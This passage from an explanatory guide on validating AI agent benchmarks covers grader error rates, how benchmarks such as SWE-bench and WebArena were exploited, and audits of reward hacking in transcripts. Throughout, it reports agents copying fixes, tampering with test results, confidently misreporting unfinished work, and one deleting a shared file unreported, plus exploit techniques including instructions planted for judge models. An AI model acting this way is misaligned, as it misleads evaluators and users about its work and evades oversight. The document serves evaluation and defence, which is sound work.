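Two reviewers are necessary because these judgements are difficult, and a single reviewer's estimate would depend heavily on who that reviewer was. Dong and colleagues had two groups of people review 104 attempts, chosen to include every case on which two AI judges had disagreed. The two groups agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.59). The share of verdicts called wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on which human group or AI judge reviewed them.

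The two error rates also give a corrected score. If $p$ is the pass rate, $u$ the share of passes that were wrong and $v$ the share of failures that were in fact correct, then the estimated share of tasks done correctly is

$$c = p(1 - u) + (1 - p)v.$$

Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, and none of the tasks is broken. Reviewers examine 50 passes and find 3 wrong, then examine 50 failures and find 10 that were correct. The corrected score is $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.792$, almost the same as the original 80%. Yet about 9% of the verdicts are wrong, since roughly 24 incorrect solutions passed and 20 correct ones failed.

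The next step depends on the claim. The insurance company in the earlier example had decided to reject the grader if it found more than two wrong verdicts in 50 passes, so it would reject this one even though the average barely changed. A safety team would examine the 10 wrongly failed attempts more closely to see whether they involved the ability it is worried about.

Three errors in 50 passes are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 16%, and the corrected score could be off by nearly 6 points either way. Most of that uncertainty comes from the passes, because at a score of 80% they count four times as much as the failures, so reviewers with time for more checks should check more passes. Even if they found no errors in 50 passes, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

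## Checking whether the benchmark can be passed without doing the tasks

Checking a sample by hand gives an estimate of how often the grader misjudged the work it received. It gives little idea of what the grader would accept from an agent that tried to fool it, because the agents in the sample may never have tried. A validator can test directly whether the grader can be fooled, and several of the tests don't need an AI model.

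### Graders that trust the agent

In SWE-bench, the agent's edit and the hidden tests run in the same container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software. The harness restores the test files before running them but leaves any other files the edit added, then reads the results from a log written inside the container. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that an edit can add a short settings file that makes the testing program report every test as passed. All 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified then counted as solved, although the edit fixed no bugs.

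This weakness is in the harness, so it exists whichever model is tested. The grader computes the score from a log that the agent can alter, and it can't detect the change. A weak model and a strong one could both score 100%, and the score would carry no information about either. More thorough tests would not help, because the false results replace the real ones.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues at UC Berkeley reviewed reported cases of reward hacking and sorted their causes into eight classes. They also wrote a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark makers, which the last column of this table draws on.

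| Flaw | Example | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | SWE-bench runs its tests where the agent's files can affect them | Grade outside the agent's container |
| Answers within reach | NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, published 5,000 questions and their answers with its code | Keep answers where the agent cannot get at them |
| Running the agent's text as code | AgentBench's database test could treat a submitted answer as a piece of program and run it | Read answers only as data |
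| Instructions to the judge | WebArena pasted answers straight into a judge model's prompt, so an answer could tell the judge how to rule | Mark off the agent's text and remove instructions from it |
| Loose text matching | WebArena passed some answers that merely contained the right word, so a long list of guesses could succeed | Require near-exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | MLE-bench, on machine learning, recorded no score when its grader crashed, and later steps didn't treat that as a failure | Count crashes as failures |
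| Trusting the agent's output | FrontierSWE, a set of very long coding tasks, took the score from a file the agent could write | Work out the score where the agent has no access |
| Needless permissions | An AgentBench container had administrator rights and a connection to the software controlling its host machine | Grant only what the task requires |

Trusting the agent's output and failing to isolate the agent did the most damage, because either flaw usually makes every task in a benchmark exploitable. Unnecessary permissions rarely break a benchmark on their own, but they make the other flaws easier to exploit. For example, an agent can look up answers on a public website only if it has internet access.

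### What BenchJack found

In April 2026 the Berkeley team published a demonstration on eight benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six of them, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any of the tasks.

BenchJack, which followed in May, automates the search. It directs a coding agent (Claude Code, in the study) to map how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, look for the eight classes of flaw, and then build an exploit and improve it to pass as many tasks as possible.

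BenchJack has to follow rules, because anyone who runs a benchmark on their own computer can edit the results, which would prove nothing. Each exploit must start the unaltered benchmark through its official entry point and use the benchmark's default agent or a minimal one. The exploit may rely only on information and actions available to a tested model.

The exploits scored close to 100% on nine of ten benchmarks. On the tenth, AgentBench, they passed 300 of 903 tasks. BenchJack also listed 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

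At least one of these scores is higher than a tested model could normally get. Some WebArena tasks are graded by a judge model, and in the exploit, the program standing in for the agent's model also received the questions meant for the judge and answered them favourably. A model under test would not normally receive those questions. The exploit didn't need this for the other WebArena tasks, because the agent's browser could open the files that held the answers.

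### Why some repairs failed

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack on it again. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | After one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
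| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

The best predictor of a repair holding was whether the grader read data produced outside the agent's control. In Terminal-Bench, the agent had administrator rights in the container where grading later took place, so it could replace the programs that the new safeguards relied on. SWE-Bench Pro's repairs moved the program that interprets test results out of the container, cut off network access and made the grading files read-only. After these repairs, the remaining exploits worked only on Python projects.

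Removing the private answers from the agent's container is not always enough. The repaired version of MLE-bench did this, but the agent could still recover the answers by matching the test questions to public data on Kaggle, the competition site the questions came from. A benchmark whose answers can be recovered this way needs new questions.

Further rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks in the four benchmarks at the bottom of the table. After three rounds it was below 10%, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any tasks in WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues say the share started near 100%, which is true of three of the four but not of AgentBench. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit, so a stronger attacker might still find one.

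### The hacker-fixer loop

BenchJack can read the grader's code, which an agent taking a test usually can't. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents could cheat without seeing that code. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told them to pass without doing the work. The models, which saw only the task description and the working environment, succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%.

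A judge model classified each pass as an exploit or a legitimate solution. The researchers manually checked the first 49 tasks with a reported exploit and found no false alarms. But papers that draw on this audit count the vulnerable tasks differently. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) gives 331 of 1,860, while *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives 409, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The 16% is therefore best read as a low estimate.

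Zhong and colleagues repair such tasks by running three AI agents in a loop. A *hacker* tries to pass without doing the task, a *fixer* changes the grader to block any exploit the hacker finds, and a *solver* attempts the task as intended. If the solver fails, the loop discards the repair. The hacker can read the grader's code, which lets a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might discover later. The fixers also share repairs between tasks that use the same grading software.

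The loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the researchers tested the results against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, publicly documented exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, the attacker's own ideas | 76% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench, publicly documented exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal-Bench, the attacker's own ideas | 39% | 17% |

KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics chips, and the same code grades every task, so one set of repairs can protect them all. The researchers measured KernelBench results on a single task. Each of the 77 Terminal-Bench tasks has its own tests, and some can't be secured by changing the grader. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file securely before deleting it, but inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

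### What a benchmark permits and what a model did

These studies show how a benchmark can be passed without doing the tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using BenchJack's exploits in normal tests, and that some of the exploits might be hard for models to create. The agents in the hacker-fixer audit were told to cheat, so the 16% figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat without being told to. Even on a completely insecure benchmark, a model that scores 60% could have done every task it passed.

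A pass is fair evidence that an agent did something close to the task if determined attackers have failed to cheat the grader. If one trick can pass every task, a pass is much weaker evidence, and the validator has to look at the transcripts too. Validators can't safely assume that an agent didn't cheat, because leading models have exploited graders without being told to.

Zhong and colleagues also distinguish reward hacking from cheating by the developer. A company that runs the test itself can give its agent the answers, and fixing the grader can't prevent this. A validator who suspects such cheating needs someone other than the company to run the test.

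### Four tests without a model

One check is to run an empty agent, which takes no action and returns nothing, so it should fail. Earlier work found that such an agent passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. A system that scores 50% on those tasks may have done real work on as few as 12% of them.

Tasks where a good agent should refuse are a useful test of restraint, so it is better to report them separately than to drop them, and also to check what the agent told the customer.

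Another trivial agent, one that always gives up, is needed to check OSWorld, because some of its tasks are impossible and the grader rewards agents that report this. After the first round of repairs, an agent that waited briefly and then declared the task impossible still passed 29 of the 369 tasks.

One check is to run a random agent, which picks among the allowed actions without looking at the task. *CogArena* (2026), which has agents take part in psychology experiments, ran each task ten times with a script that pressed a random valid key on every trial. In an early run, random responses passed four scoring rules too easily, so the makers tightened two, dropped one and replaced the other. Several runs are necessary because a random agent sometimes passes by luck.

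Running empty and random agents takes few resources, but it reveals only accidental passes. It would not have revealed any of BenchJack's main exploits, because each requires a deliberate action.

*The reference solution should pass* under the same time and memory limits as the agents. Without this check, a broken harness that fails everything would look secure. The solution should pass again after any repair to the grader.

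This test covers only one way of doing the task. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of an honest AI solver. The final repaired grader blocked every attack they tried but also rejected every honest attempt, because it had disabled a standard submission method that the reference solution didn't use. They then had to loosen two of the defences. Honest solutions from several agents make a better test set.

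*The validator grades the work again in a clean environment.* It copies only the files the task asked for into a fresh container and runs the grader there, much as the locked protocol of SWE-Bench Pro V2 does. If a pass turns into a failure, either the agent tampered with the old environment or the copy left out something the work needs, so each such case needs to be inspected.

Zeng and colleagues measured how much this helps on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded when it tried to cheat and, in the last column, when it worked honestly.

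| State of the benchmark | Documented exploits | Own ideas | Able to read the grader | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.4% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Graded in a clean environment | 18.3% | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Clean environment and hacker-fixer loop | 5.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| The same, without validating repairs | 4.9% | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Clean grading stopped most documented exploits without penalizing honest agents. It barely helped against attackers that could read the grader, because they can build the deception into the work they submit. On one task, for example, the files copied over for grading included the agent's own versions of the tests. If a benchmark's grading code is public, a validator should give most weight to the column for attackers that can read it.

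Even with clean grading, wrong solutions can also pass if the tests are weak. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write wrong solutions to 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro V2, and wrong solutions still passed on 23 of them.

### Testing a judge model

When a model does the grading, the agent's own account of its work can affect the grade. *GAUGE* (2026) describes a shop task in which a customer wanted all pending t-shirt orders changed to a purple v-neck. The agent made 12 of 13 tool calls correctly and announced that both modifications had "been completed successfully", but one order in the database had not changed. The agent still scored 7 out of 7 on two automated measures of satisfaction, and a panel of people gave it 5.5. Human ratings are not a reliable standard either, since a person gave 10 out of 10 to a maths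 tutoring session that ended with the wrong answer.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) tested the effect of tone by telling one agent to write confidently and play down any problems. Judges credited it with many more successes, although it had completed almost the same share of tasks.

A validator can test a judge with answers of known quality. The worthless ones should include an empty reply, a confident report of work that was never done, a fluent but wrong answer, and a reply containing an instruction to pass it. The set also needs some correct answers in plain, hesitant language, since a judge that rejects everything would otherwise pass the test. The judge should grade each answer several times, because its verdict may vary.

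*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses another method that works on real transcripts. A judge evaluates the same attempt in full, then without the agent's closing message, and then with only the user's requests, the tool calls and their results. If the verdict changes when the agent's words are removed, the judge was relying on them.

These tests more easily catch a judge that believes false claims than one that overlooks mistakes. A judge that rejects an invented report may still miss one wrong tool call among thirteen. Where a program can check the final state, Zhang and colleagues let that check override whatever the agent said, because an agent can say it has cancelled a booking when it hasn't.

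### Asking the owners for an audit

Most validators can't repeat BenchJack's work, but they can ask a benchmark's owners whether anyone has attacked it and what happened. A good answer includes which model carried out the attack, how many attempts it made and whether it could read the grader.

The result of such a check depends heavily on which model is used to attack the benchmark. On 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan asked models for edits that passed the tests without solving the problem, then ran those edits and the reference solution to compare their behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing edit that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. Some of these differences may be harmless. With Sonnet 5.5, they affected a case described in the bug report on only 21.8% of the tasks.

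The owners should also explain how they confirmed each exploit. When Rajan hid the reference solution from the attacker, 31% of the attacker's passing "exploits" turned out to be the correct fix. Counting these as exploits would have made the tests look worse than they were.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, describe the kind of audit benchmark users should ask for. They attacked their own graders before release and published examples of the attacks that worked, along with the countermeasures. In one attack on a speed test, a program stored its earlier results and returned them whenever the same input came up again. It appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The grader now changes the input on every timed run. An audit like this still misses any attack the testers didn't think of, and it goes out of date as models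 improve.

### What tight isolation costs

Each safeguard can also make a test less like real work. Programmers look things up, install packages and read other people's code, and an agent without a network connection can do none of this. Its score may understate how useful it would be in an office with network access. A benchmark about finding information online can't cut off the web. Keeping a fixed copy of websites and software makes results easier to repeat, but Buchanan and colleagues point out that it also makes the environment less realistic.

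Time limits can also distort a comparison. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-percentage-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4, but it closed when both had more time. The slower scaffold was just as capable, which matters to a buyer whose staff can wait.

Stricter graders may reject unusual but valid solutions. In Zhong and colleagues' work on Terminal-Bench, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65% after the repairs. On one task, new tests stopped agents from faking a successful statistical fit but also failed agents that used a slightly different, legitimate method. Zeng and colleagues kept the loss to about two points by replaying known honest solutions after each repair and having a fresh agent attempt the task. Without these checks and a review of each repair, the loss was about 22 points.

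If the budget allows, a validator can run the same tasks twice, once under tight isolation and once with the access that users would have. The isolated score is better evidence of what the agent can do unaided, while the open score is closer to ordinary use. A much higher open score could mean that the agent used its tools well or that it found the answers instead of working them out.

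## Reading transcripts to see whether passes were earned

The grader checks only the end result of an agent's work, so a validator has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent earned a pass. For example, when an agent scores higher with internet access than without it, its transcripts can show whether it read documentation or copied the answers.

### Answers within reach during the test

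Runtime contamination means that an agent can find answers while the test is running. Benchmarks made from old bugs are especially prone to it because the fixes are already on GitHub. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks also came with the project's later git history (its record of saved changes), which included the fix.

Finding such an answer takes some skill. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark for several programming languages, came from a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* how an agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq on its machine, which was newer than the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent concluded that somebody had already fixed it and started looking for the fix. A weaker agent might have missed the clue or not known where to look, which is one reason more capable agents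 find more of these answers.

### What Cursor found in 731 transcripts

Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant and its own model, Composer 2.5. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw each task and transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had taken the fix from the git history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

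Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed harness, which removed the git history until grading began and blocked the network except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

The model often copied answers that it could have worked out, which is why the 63% is consistent with a drop of only 14 points. If the 731 transcripts came from the run that scored 87.1%, about 637 attempts passed, and about 401 of those had retrieved the fix. Discarding them leaves 236 passes, or 32% of the tasks. Yet the same model passed about 534 tasks in the sealed harness. Even if these included all 236 passes without retrieval and all 94 earlier failures, at least 204 must have been tasks on which it had previously retrieved the fix.

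The share of unearned passes shows how unreliable the original score is. Subtracting those passes from the score underestimates the assistant's ability, and a sealed rerun gives a better estimate.

Sealing the harness also changed comparisons between models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, with both models at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the sealed one. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last among the 18 model settings Jain lists. Copying seemed to increase with effort. Opus 4.8 lost 4 to 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 to 9 at the two highest.

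Cursor competes with some of the companies whose models it tested, and it promotes its own benchmark, built from private code. But Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap in the SWE-Bench Pro results, so the study doesn't look slanted in Cursor's favour. The exact gaps depend on the set-up. Cursor's copies of the tasks predated an update to SWE-bench that removed later git history, and agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

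### Scale AI's three labels

Cursor's auditor looked for retrieved answers, but an agent can also get an unearned pass through a mistake that the grader overlooks. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, separated these cases in an audit of 3,810 passes on five benchmarks. They work at Scale AI, and some of them helped create two of the benchmarks, MCP Atlas and SWE Atlas. They gave each pass one of three labels:

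- *Legitimate:* the agent did the intended work. This is the default unless a judge finds evidence against it.
- *Unearned:* the agent didn't do the intended work, but there is too little evidence that it deliberately exploited the test.
- *Unearned violation:* the transcript shows a specific way around the test, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It invented a constant that happened to produce an answer starting with those characters, and the judges labelled this a violation. In a SWE Atlas task, an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the required one. That pass was unearned, but nothing suggested that the agent was trying to fool the grader.

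The middle label is less reliable evidence of an unearned pass than the count of violations, because it also covers agents that edit far more files than a task calls for. Luo and colleagues say that this doesn't in itself prove a pass unearned.

A program first flags suspicious events, such as a search through git history or contact with an outside website. A judge model then reads every transcript, flagged or not, and chooses a label. A second judge tries to overturn that label. If the first judge called the pass legitimate, the second looks for a violation without seeing the verdict. If the first called it unearned, the second sees the reasoning and checks whether the evidence supports it. A different model settles disagreements, which changed 7.9% of cases.

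Two of the researchers also labelled 39 transcripts independently. They agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them, or 87.2%, but the kappa was only 0.25. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_e$ is about 0.83. Most of the sample must have fallen into one category, so two people could often agree without being good at spotting the exceptions. With all three labels, the two researchers agreed on 31 cases and the kappa was 0.54. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other.

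The AI judges gave the same label as the researchers in all 31 of those cases. This is encouraging, but the 31 exclude the eight cases on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

### The rise and fall in violations

On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 both passed, the share with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5. Among OpenAI's models, the share rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, and a task counted as having a violation if any passing attempt involved one. Fable 5 had only one attempt, so the comparison between the two Claude models probably understates the increase.

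The newest models reversed the trend. The rate was 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

These rates cover only tasks the models passed, which creates a selection effect. If a model stops copying a fix and then fails the task, the task drops out of the calculation instead of counting as an honest attempt. Fable 5.1 passed 36 of the 49 tasks used to compare the two earlier Claude models. Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of the other 13. On the 36 tasks both Fable models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was 67%, so selection explains only about 7 points of the fall from 73% to 11%.

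The counts for all sampled tasks show how misleading the pass rate had become:

| Model | Tasks | Passed | With a violation | Otherwise unearned | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 66 | 22 | 0 | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 104 | 2 | 29 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 71 | 2 | 31 |
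| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 0 | 4 | 92 |

Fable 5.1 passed 16 fewer tasks than Fable 5 but had 19 more legitimate passes. A buyer comparing only pass rates would have preferred Fable 5, which cheated more. Fable 5's 13 legitimate passes may understate what it could do, since it might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on. The pass counts also don't estimate scores on the whole benchmark. Two OpenAI models passed every task in their sample, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks they were known to pass.

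Most of the fall came from fewer agents taking solutions from git history. Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better-behaved models, because access to git history and the internet varied between runs, and the newest models may have had less opportunity to cheat. Scale AI owns SWE-Bench Pro, so it also has an interest in showing that people can repair and keep using such benchmarks, although its audit exposed serious problems in its own product.

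How often a model cheats depends heavily on how much opportunity the benchmark gives it. GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate was 68% on SWE-Bench Pro, 13% on Terminal-Bench and 4% on SWE Atlas. A model's cheating rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how many passes it earned on another.

### Telling agents not to cheat

Agents may look up answers because nobody told them not to. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested this at the security company Dreadnode. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a secret string called the flag. The agents could search the web, and many of the puzzles have published solutions.

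Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the model to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. The third listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

| Instructions | Tasks with a cheating attempt | Passes with signs of cheating | Tasks passed without any |
|---|---|---|---|
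| No mention of cheating | 33.0% | 37.1% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately | 18.6% | 14.7% | 36.0% |
| Forbidden actions and a threat | 8.5% | 5.9% | 34.4% |

Of the 22 models, 21 tried cheating at least once when given no instructions about it. Warnings against cheating reduced it, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest version. Web searches for answers fell sharply, but searches of the test environment for flags or answer files did not, and seven models began making them only under the strictest instructions.

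The warnings also revealed ability that cheating had hidden. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without a warning, 8 of them cleanly. When told to solve the puzzles legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Each model had only one run per task and condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance could move a result by about four tasks. The rise from 8 to 20 clean passes is too large to dismiss as luck, but many smaller changes are not. Kouremetis's (2026) blog summary, also called *Every Model Cheats*, says that warnings increased cheating in four models, but the full paper treats these increases as noise.

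A warning is easy to add to any test, but a test that includes one can't show how the agent would behave for a user who forgot to give it.

### Why audits give such different rates

An earlier audit of Cybench found hardly any successful cheating. In late 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, used an AI tool to search its old evaluation records, and people checked each case of successful cheating it found. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* lists three cases in which GPT-5 used a published solution on Cybench and one in which o3 did. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice read a newer version of the code, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests but plainly would not have fixed the problem.

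CAISI's result differs from Dreadnode's partly because the two counted cheating differently. CAISI counted cheating that worked, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheated if the transcript contained any sign of cheating, including a search that found nothing useful. Their 37.1% is therefore probably higher than the share of passes that depended on cheating. They also tested newer models and gave every agent web search tools.

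CAISI found many more failed attempts to cheat than successful ones. Every model guessed at a Cybench flag at least once, but none guessed correctly. Some agents edited the tests in SWE-bench, but the harness restored them before grading. These failures don't inflate scores, but they show which safeguards work.

NIST also describes an agent cheating without looking anything up. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a known flaw by sending a specially written request that would trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a pass. A search for copied answers would not catch this.

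### Tests built to reveal cheating

Transcripts are easier to judge when the task makes cheating unmistakable. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. No honest solution could pass, so every pass counted as cheating. Leading models often passed anyway, and stronger ones generally did so more often. Kouremetis and colleagues report that stricter instructions cut the cheating rate on these tasks from over 85% to as low as 1%.

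The pass rate on impossible tasks measures an agent's willingness to cheat when it can't pass honestly. It doesn't measure how many passes were unearned on ordinary tasks, which can be solved honestly. The instructions must also state clearly that they take priority over the tests. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably assume that the tests show what the user really wants.

Other researchers design tasks that can be solved honestly but also contain a tempting shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect their use without a judge. The count is reliable for the planted shortcuts but not for any others the agent finds. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), the shortcuts include skipping a verification step and tampering with functions used for scoring. The 13 models tested had no internet access and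 cheated at rates from 0% to 13.9%.

Such tasks can also test the auditors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems: a judge model, extra hidden tests, and a check for edited test files. The judge worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Unclear cases are harder to settle because people may disagree about them too.

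The security company Gray Swan launched the newest comparison across companies, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

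The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scenarios include damage that a benchmark's grader might not detect. One agent, asked to free space in a shared file store, deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. A high rate on the tracker gives a validator reason to read more transcripts, but it can't be used to correct a score on another benchmark.

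### Cheating or good use of tools

Marking every web search as cheating would penalise useful behaviour. Kouremetis and colleagues allowed searches for general techniques, such as a known attack on a type of encryption, but not searches for the published solution to a particular puzzle.

The line is harder to draw with software because it depends on whose work the benchmark is meant to represent. Suppose an agent discovers that a newer release of a library already contains the fix. For a team that uses the library, finding this and recommending an upgrade could be excellent work. But the library's maintainers would have no newer release to consult, so on a benchmark meant to represent their work, copying the fix isn't evidence that the agent could write it.

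NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended to measure, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule or could have known better. This definition is sensible for judging a score, but anyone planning to trust the agent with real work will also care whether it knowingly ignored its instructions. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended.

An agent's own explanation may not show whether it cheated, so asking the agent is no substitute for reading what it did. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. In the other 28%, an auditor had only the agent's actions to go on. Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five leading models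 the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks in 2026 cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### When the model recognises the test

Transcripts show how an agent behaved during a test, but it may behave differently elsewhere. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make cheating more likely, as in the jq task, where signs of an old bug led the agent to search for the fix. It could also make an agent more careful than it would be with a user.

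Dreadnode's strictest instructions began with a statement that the evaluation was "monitored for integrity". Some of the improvement may have come from that statement, and that part might not carry over to unmonitored work. Sealing the harness could have a similar effect, because a project with no history and no network access doesn't look like a normal workplace.

Jain warns that as models become more aware of being evaluated, they may change their behaviour in subtler ways that a sealed harness doesn't prevent. Transcripts that show no cheating are good evidence that the agent earned those passes, but weaker evidence that it will behave as well in real use.

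Transcripts also can't expose an answer that the model memorised in training, since it can write the fix without looking anything up.

### Checking a sample and running the test again

A validator can combine the methods from these audits:

1. Before reading anything, write down which sources the agent may use and which would give away the answer. Base this on the work that the score is supposed to represent.
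2. Draw a random sample of passes, add some failures, and shuffle them. Remove the grade and any grader output before giving them to the auditors. If auditors know that an attempt passed, they may be too ready to accept its method, and a sample of passes alone would reveal the outcome.
3. Search every transcript with a program for warning signs, such as the project's web address, commands that read later git history, or attempts to open answer files. Then have a judge model read the transcripts in full. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their judge often missed clues in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so the program caught things the judge did not.
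4. Have people review all flagged cases and some unflagged ones. For each suspected copy, compare what the agent saw with what it submitted. In one SWE-Bench Pro attempt, 78% of the names in the code overlapped with those in the fix the agent had just opened.
5. Run the same tasks again in a sealed harness, with the same model, scaffold and budget, and read a sample of the new transcripts too.
6. Report both scores, the share of passes that were unearned, and exactly what the agent could reach in each run.

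The second reading matters because sealing often leaves gaps. Luo and colleagues blocked the git command that one agent had used to read a protected file, and repeating the command confirmed that it no longer worked. But another copy of the hidden test remained in the environment, and one of seven new attempts found it. In another task, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different websites, so blocking one address would not have helped. Cursor's sealed harness still allowed access to package sites. CAISI had seen o3 install a newer version of a library from such a site and read the corrected code, so a harness also needs to restrict which versions an agent can download.

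If no transcript in the sample shows cheating, the rate could still be above zero. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all passes involved cheating. The chance of seeing none in 60 randomly chosen passes is $(1-p)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049.$$

So 60 clean transcripts still allow a cheating rate of about 5%. The *rule of three* estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of transcripts. A validator would need about 300 clean transcripts to bring the limit down to 1%. The rule assumes that the auditors catch every case. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 60 transcripts rises to about 6%.

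The insurance company considering a coding assistant had decided to reject the claim if there was any sign that agents had looked up the original fix. Sixty clean transcripts would meet that standard. A hidden cheating rate of 5% would account for about four percentage points of an 80% score, which is unlikely to change a decision about a ten-person trial. If the transcripts did show copying, the company should rely on the sealed score, because nobody has published fixes for the bugs in its private code.

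## Checking for training and selection aimed at the benchmark

A validator also needs to know what the developer did before the test, which transcripts don't show. A developer can fit a system to a benchmark in four ways, none of which requires bad intent.

| Route | What the developer does | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | Trains on public text that includes the tasks or their fixes | The model remembers answers |
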